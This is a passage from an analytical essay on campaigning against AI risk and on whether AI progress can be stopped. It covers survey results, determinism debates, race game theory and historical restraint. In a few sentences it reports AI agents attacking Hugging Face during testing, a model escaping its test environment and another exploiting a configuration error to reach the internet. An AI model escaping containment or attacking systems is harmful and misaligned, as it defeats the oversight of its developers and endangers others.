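These distinctions matter to campaigners because a message that works on indifferent people may fail on resigned ones. Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20–21 October 2025, using 18 messages, three on each of six themes.

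The survey used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. A message's score rises when people pick it as the most compelling and falls when they pick it as the least. Unlike a rating scale, this method prevents respondents from calling every message very persuasive.

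Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last overall. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract calls it the weakest theme "across all demographics".

The ranking can't show that warnings about extinction don't work at all. Because every win for one message is a loss for another, some theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had made people want to act. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone might say about a theme. One unpopular message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality, pulled the average for mental health down from about zero. Better messages about extinction might likewise have raised that theme's rank.

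Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why people don't respond to warnings about extinction. The researchers accept that extinction is a real danger, so they have no obvious motive to dismiss it. However, two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which advocates campaigning on everyday harms. They acknowledge that they inferred the three reasons from research on other subjects and have no experiments on AI to support them.

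- **Fear of death.** People avoid reminders that they will die. If this were the main cause, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done about as badly. Children should have been a difficult theme too, because participants in focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.
- **Exponential growth.** People underestimate how quickly a process speeds up when it feeds on itself, so rapid AI progress seems unreal to them. In March 2026, 51% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI was developing faster than they had expected, which fits. But about half of the respondents in the Future of Life Institute's survey expected superhuman AI within five years, so a belief that it is far away can't be the whole reason.
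- **No personal connection.** People engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives. This fits the results best, since almost everyone has a job or knows a child, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The researchers use the third reason to explain why nuclear war was different. They argue that the 1983 television film *The Day After* succeeded because many viewers remembered the Second World War. But the studies done after the broadcast found no effect on policy preferences, so the film is a poor example of a warning that moved the public.

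A simpler explanation is that most people don't think extinction from AI is likely. A petition to prevent something improbable is less attractive than one about job losses that most people expect. People may also think a signature is useless against a global race to build superhuman AI. The experiment didn't measure either belief, but it could have done so with only two more questions, asking the same 1,063 people how likely extinction was and whether petitions could help prevent it.

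Even jobs, the winning theme, may not bring people into politics. People in the focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The clearest case of people acting together against AI is local resistance to data centres. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that data centre cancellations reached a record in the first quarter of 2026 amid this resistance, while executives at several leading AI companies still considered AI as inevitable as the internet. In the Quinnipiac poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. Given three possible reasons, 72% of opponents chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Extinction was not an option, so the poll did not measure how many opponents had it in mind.

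## Whether technological progress can be stopped

Executives who consider AI as inevitable as the internet are repeating an old argument about machines. According to the inevitability argument, somebody will build a technology whatever anyone decides, so opposing it is futile. Its strongest form runs roughly like this:

1. People can't unlearn what they know. A government can close a laboratory, but others will still understand how to build the thing, or at least know that it is possible.
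2. Rivals overtake whoever abstains. A company or country that stops loses its position and doesn't prevent the outcome.
3. The gains are too large for everyone to forgo. Even if most people refuse, somebody will want the money, the power or the cures enough to go ahead.
4. So somebody will build it.
5. So trying to prevent it is pointless.

Even if somebody is certain to build superhuman AI one day, people's decisions may still affect when that happens, who builds it and how safe it is.

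The US government relies mostly on the premise about rivals. In September 2026, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he appealed to the gains from AI, calling it the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution. He said the United States would not allow anything to "control or stifle" it (The Daily Jagran, 2026, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*).

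Some executives now accept that a company that stops alone may fall behind, but reject the conclusion that nobody can stop. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown so that safety research could catch up. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

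The government's own policy is also hard to reconcile with the view that AI progress is inevitable. Days before the Shenzhen speech, it moved to stop Chinese companies from remotely using American AI chips in data centres in other countries, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. Such controls make sense only if governments can at least slow AI development.

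### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to adapt to it. The economist Heilbroner (1967) defended it carefully in *Do Machines Make History?* He thought technology followed a fixed sequence, so that no society could reach the steam-mill before the hand-mill, or nuclear power before electricity.

His evidence was that several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology makes few sudden leaps (nobody experimented with electricity in 1500), and that many scientists would be willing to predict its general direction 25 or even 50 years ahead. He explained the sequence by what people in each age know and what their industries can make. To build their engines, James Watt and Matthew Boulton had to understand steam and also make a piston that fit its cylinder.

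Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that if one team refuses to develop a technology, a rival will develop it anyway. If five teams are close to the same result, one team's refusal delays it only slightly. But simultaneous discovery doesn't show what happens when a law or a shared fear restrains all five.

Heilbroner limited his theory to societies that wanted to develop technology. Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy. Interchangeable parts failed to take root in France and then England for lack of government interest or market demand, but later succeeded in the United States, where the government supported them and labour was expensive. Heilbroner also thought determinism was the problem of one historical period, when markets and science had released technical change but the means of controlling it were still rudimentary. He expected the problem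 to last until the public had far more control over technology. So his theory gives little support to people who use determinism as a reason not to seek that control.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. He calls this the technological completion conjecture. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where people pour the sand determines which parts fill first, but the whole box fills if they keep pouring.

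The conjecture has no time limit, so it is compatible with a delay of ten years or a thousand. It also applies only if development continues. A technology that killed everyone would end development and leave other possible technologies undeveloped, so the order in which people build things could matter enormously. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability doesn't imply using it. He writes that the conjecture could be false if a possible technology is too difficult ever to develop, or if people never develop it even though research continues.

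### Choices that later look inevitable

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Winner (1986) rejected what he called naive technological determinism, the idea that technology develops purely through an internal dynamic and then moulds society to fit. He also objected to explaining everything by the social forces behind a machine, because this implies that the machine itself doesn't matter. He argued that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, and that their choices then become fixed in equipment, investment and habit, which makes them very hard to change.

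On this account, a technology can become hard to stop even if it was never inevitable. Cars are hard to give up in a city built around them, but its planners could have chosen differently. By the same reasoning, opponents of AI have less time to stop it than they might like, because companies are already spending heavily on data centres and employers are reorganising work.

Mars Hill Audio's introduction to an excerpt from Winner's earlier book, *Autonomous Technology* (1977), explains his term "reverse adaptation" as people adjusting their goals to fit the technical means available. The Americans who told Ipsos both that AI should slow down and that people need to keep up with it may be an example.

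In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace used examples to challenge the argument that technological progress is inevitable. Grace, who also led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, wrote the essay for people who fear extinction from AI but dismiss slowing it down as futile or extreme. She pointed out that people pursue hardly any of the technologies they could, and often hold back even valuable ones for safety or ethical reasons. For example, US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

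People can also neglect a technology that would bring large benefits. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. Penicillin is only modest evidence for this, because the delay lasted eleven years and the drug is now used worldwide.

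### Four meanings of "cannot be stopped"

People who say that nobody can stop a technology may mean any of four things.

| Goal | What opponents would have to achieve | An example of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never built | Nobody ever builds it | Human cloning, so far |
| Delayed | People build it later than they could have | Strep A vaccines |
| Redirected | People build a different version or use another method | Nuclear tests, which moved underground |
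| Not deployed | People build it but don't use it | Nuclear weapons in war since 1945 |

It is hard to guarantee that nobody will ever build a technology, because a single exception would break the guarantee. Delaying it is far easier, but Grace suspects that people concerned about AI often treat temporary delays as worthless.

She argues that even a delay of a year or two could be valuable. Safety researchers would have longer to work, and a government that is easier to negotiate with might replace a hostile one. Public opinion can also change fast, as it did in February 2020 when COVID-19 spread. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she quotes, is much more pessimistic. He argues that if the leading companies all refrained, others would reach the same point soon afterwards, because computer chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. They disagree partly about how long a delay would last and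 partly about whether anyone could make AI safe in that time.

Others think a delay would be possible but unwise. Safety researchers may learn more from advanced systems than from weak ones, so if the world can slow down only for a limited time, it may be better to wait until systems are more advanced. Grace thinks either slowing down now or waiting could turn out to be better.

Recent critics of inevitability mostly accept that AI will exist but dispute that people have to use it in a particular way. Avriel Epps, a professor at the University of California, Riverside, told Axios that the underlying technology is here to stay but need not become indispensable or replace humans. Rogers (2025), in *Emphasizing Deliberation and Critical Thinking in an AI Hype World*, thinks bans are unlikely to work and recommends slower, more deliberate use in education and research. The Knight First Amendment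 Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing AI methods from making products, adopting them and spreading them through society. It reports that AI spreads slowly where safety is critical.

These replies work well against the claim that every school must use a chatbot, but they are weaker on extinction, because an AI system could do harm before anyone sells it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. If a system could escape from a laboratory and kill everyone, a promise not to deploy it would not prevent that. People who fear that outcome therefore need to delay some systems or change how companies build them, as well as control their use.

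### The race as a two-player game

Grace's essay also uses game theory to examine the premise about rivals. A simpler game shows how much the incentive to race depends on the size of the danger. Suppose countries A and B can each race to build powerful AI or abstain. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead. Each racer also adds a chance q of a catastrophe in which both countries lose 100.

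| | B abstains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A abstains** | A: 0; B: 0 | A: −10 − 100q; B: 10 − 100q |
| **A races** | A: 10 − 100q; B: −10 − 100q | A: −200q; B: −200q |

If B abstains, A should race when 10 − 100q > 0. If B races, A should race too when −200q > −10 − 100q. Both conditions simplify to q < 10%, and B faces the same choice.

| Outcome for A | q = 5% | q = 15% |
| --- | --- | --- |
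| Both abstain | 0 | 0 |
| A races alone | 5 | −5 |
| A is left behind | −15 | −25 |
| Both race | −10 | −30 |

At 5%, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get −10, when both would have got 0 by abstaining. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what people usually have in mind when they talk about an arms race. At 15%, each country does better by abstaining whatever the other does. Even if a country is certain its rival will race, joining would only add to the danger.

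The 10% threshold is the gain divided by the loss from the catastrophe. With the same gain, a loss of 1,000 would put the threshold at 1%. People who find extinction uniquely bad should therefore set the threshold far lower than people who count only deaths.

Grace's game gives a different result because the danger is the same whether one side builds or both do. A side loses 1 by building, and if it builds alone, it takes 10 from the other. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of destruction, in which each side loses 10. The expected value is therefore −1 for a side that builds alone and −10 for the side that stays out. Each side gets −6 if both build and 0 if neither does. Each side should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do.

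With the same payoffs, both sides should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. Between those figures, each should do what the other does. So the argument for joining a race is much stronger if a second racer adds little danger. Anyone who says "they will do it anyway" needs to explain why two reckless projects are hardly more dangerous than one.

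Helping a reckless rival to be safer can also work better than trying to beat it. In one of Grace's more detailed models, a cautious player faces an opponent who puts all its effort into speed. If the cautious player puts all its effort into safety, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 0, but half the benefit of its safety work also reaches the opponent. With the values Grace chose, including a 7% chance that unsafe AI causes doom, full effort on safety is still best. She stresses that the models are crude and sensitive to their settings.

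All of these games assume a human winner. Grace (2023) points out in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that the AI itself might win, in which case building it first is worth nothing.

The game also assumes that countries A and B agree about q. If they disagree, the country that is less worried has an advantage. Suppose A thinks q is 2% and B thinks it is 20%. A will race, and B will abstain because it believes that racing would make a terrible situation worse. A then has little reason to sign a treaty, since it expects to race alone and gain 8. B could threaten to race unless A stops, but A has no reason to believe the threat, because B thinks carrying it out would be disastrous.

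Verification is missing too. At q = 5%, a country that secretly breaks an agreement to abstain gains 5 if nobody notices. If its rival finds out and starts racing, both get −10. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if the chance of detection is above one in three. At q = 1%, a cheater gains 9 if undetected and loses only 2 if caught, so the chance of detection must exceed 82% to deter cheating. Governments that think AI is fairly safe would need much better inspection to trust one another.

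When more companies join the race, the risk each one adds can look harmless. If ten companies each add an independent 2% chance of catastrophe, the total chance is about 18%, but each company is still well below the 10% at which it would choose to stop. The companies would need a common limit, which becomes harder to agree on and enforce with each additional company.

The game also leaves out benefits that everyone shares. If AI gave each country a further 10 through medicine and growth, whichever country built it, both would be better off if they both raced than if they both abstained, as long as q was below 5%. People who think the danger is very small can therefore oppose a slowdown without believing that progress is inevitable.

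### Past attempts at restraint

The spread of nuclear weapons is the best-known case of a pessimistic forecast proving wrong. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but more than sixty years later only nine have them. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan worked towards a bomb and gave up, while South Africa built six and dismantled them.

Material and political obstacles, rather than a lack of knowledge, explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design. People can't unlearn how to build a bomb, but would-be nuclear powers also needed enriched uranium or plutonium, which require large, visible plants to make. They also faced pressure from the superpowers, and some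 had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally.

The spread of nuclear weapons to nine countries is also a failure of restraint. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads. Non-proliferation mostly kept new countries out of an arms race that the leading powers continued. The equivalent for AI would be stopping smaller companies while the largest ones continued, which would do little to reduce the danger from the most capable systems.

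Test bans redirected nuclear programmes more than they stopped them. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to end tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Radioactive fallout declined, but both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, almost all underground. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions has never entered into force, but North Korea was the only country known to have exploded a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025.

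The Biological Weapons Convention is the strongest argument for distrust. It opened for signature in 1972 and banned a whole class of weapons, but it did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government admitted the violation only in 1992.

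The Soviet Union's violation of the biological weapons treaty shows that a government can sign a ban, cheat on a huge scale and avoid proof for almost twenty years. It doesn't show that the United States was wrong to give up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty. The secret programme never gave the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, partly because the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that abandoned advanced AI might have no comparable deterrent.

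Biologists have restrained themselves with more success, though usually for short periods. In 1974 a group of leading scientists asked colleagues to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The following year a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety rules that still prohibited the most dangerous experiments. Regulators later relaxed many of the rules as the feared accidents didn't happen, and by 1982 patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria. The scientists had sought only a delay, which gave them time to check whether the work was safe, so the arrival of insulin didn't mean they had failed.

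Editing the genes of human embryos in ways their descendants would inherit is a closer test of the premise about rivals. Countries could hope to gain from it, but Grace notes that hardly any have pursued it, even without an explicit agreement. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and there was no rush to copy him.

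One scientist was enough to break the taboo against creating gene-edited children. This mattered little to most people, because a few edited children don't endanger everyone else. Restraint over AI would have to be far stricter if a single system could cause extinction. The historical cases are therefore encouraging evidence that a technology can be delayed, but much weaker evidence that every violation can be prevented.

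### Temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts, Grace's research group, has looked for further cases of restraint. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers technologies that people or organisations gave up because of harms to others, even though they could have expected substantial value from them. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* summarises the three detailed investigations the group has published.

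| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main source of resistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards blocked or delayed them |

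According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, social norms were powerful in all three cases, especially when regulators enforced them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would have lost its standing among doctors and perhaps its whole business. Regulators also had little reason to take risks, since the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

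Restraint could also sustain itself. Opponents of geoengineering argued that nobody had shown it to be safe, while opposing the experiments that might have done so. In the United States, safety rules made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Companies therefore built fewer plants and learned less about building them cheaply. But norms of restraint could collapse quickly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

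The three cases are weaker evidence than they appear from the large numbers. AI Impacts says it is most uncertain about who would have received the value. A vaccine that arrives a month earlier may save thousands of lives without earning its maker much more, so the company was perhaps never very tempted. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep a large share of the value they create. None of the three technologies offered a clear military advantage. Because AI Impacts was looking for examples of restraint, its project can't show how often people give in to temptation.

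AI Impacts also lists reasons why restraint may be harder with AI. The taboo on geoengineering arose while few people worked on it, whereas thousands have built careers in AI. A half-built nuclear plant is easy to recognise, but from outside, a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. The danger from most past technologies also grew roughly in proportion to how much people built. Regulation that stopped 95% of nuclear plants would have prevented about 95% of the waste, but stopping 95% of dangerous AI systems might achieve very little.

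### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have stopped some of their own work, though only briefly. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

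In September another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems and repaired the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, but had not verified the company's fixes.

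The pauses disprove only the most extreme version of the premise about rivals, that competition prevents a leading company from stopping even for a week. Eleven days is too short for a competitor to gain much. The companies chose when to stop and when to start again, and OpenAI used its second pause to make further training possible. A better test would be a pause of a year or more while rivals catch up and investors complain, which no leading AI company has tried.

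The US government has refused to require anything of the kind. Trump said in September that "negative forces" were raising concerns about things that would not happen. Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Congress was too divided to act, and that major safety laws or global cooperation seemed unlikely before a serious incident. Two months later, Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that the US opposed "globalist regulation" of AI in any form (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026).

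China's position is more open to cooperation, but cooperation wouldn't necessarily slow AI down. Xi Jinping has called for AI development to be a "symphony of international cooperation" and has promoted open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Restraint becomes harder to enforce when more people have advanced models. Grace nevertheless saw an opportunity in the usual argument that the United States would slow down if China did. If that is true, China could propose a mutual slowdown and expect the Americans to accept, though Trump's statements make it doubtful that they would.

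NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq stock index fell 5.5% and the chipmaker Nvidia 9.3% on the Thursday after the Democrats' sweeping victory in the November midterm elections, and attributes the falls to fear of closer scrutiny of data centres. If that is right, at least some investors thought that politics could affect the pace of AI. However, the scandal over Nvidia's former chief executive may also have worried investors that month.

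A bill to halt new data centres until Congress passes safeguards has been in committee since June. One executive told NDTV that limits on data centres would hardly affect AI before 2028, because the capacity already under construction would be enough until then. Winner's point about early choices applies here, since each completed data centre makes a later slowdown more expensive.

### A belief that can make itself true

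People who believe a technology can't be stopped can help bring it about. An official who thinks no treaty could hold won't spend years negotiating one, and a researcher who thinks somebody will build dangerous AI anyway may decide she might as well build it herself. If enough people reason this way, the technology gets built, and they take that as proof that they were right.

In Grace's game, if the chance of destruction is 50%, each side is better off building once it thinks the other is more than 20% likely to build. Two governments that would both prefer to abstain could therefore end up racing because each moderately suspected the other. A politician who says that the race is unstoppable strengthens that suspicion. The effect depends on the size of the danger, though. If building is the better choice whatever the other side does, confidence in the rival's restraint makes no difference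 without an enforceable agreement.

Grace also noticed a double standard among people who worry about extinction. Many of them spent years on the extremely difficult problem of making superhuman AI safe, but gave up on slowing it down as soon as they thought of an obstacle. She calls this a "can't do attitude". But optimism alone isn't enough to make a slowdown work. The diplomats who negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, would have done better to insist on inspections.

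In arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, Kennedy warned that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear powers, and five months later he secured a partial ban. His forecast might have come true if governments had treated it as inevitable.
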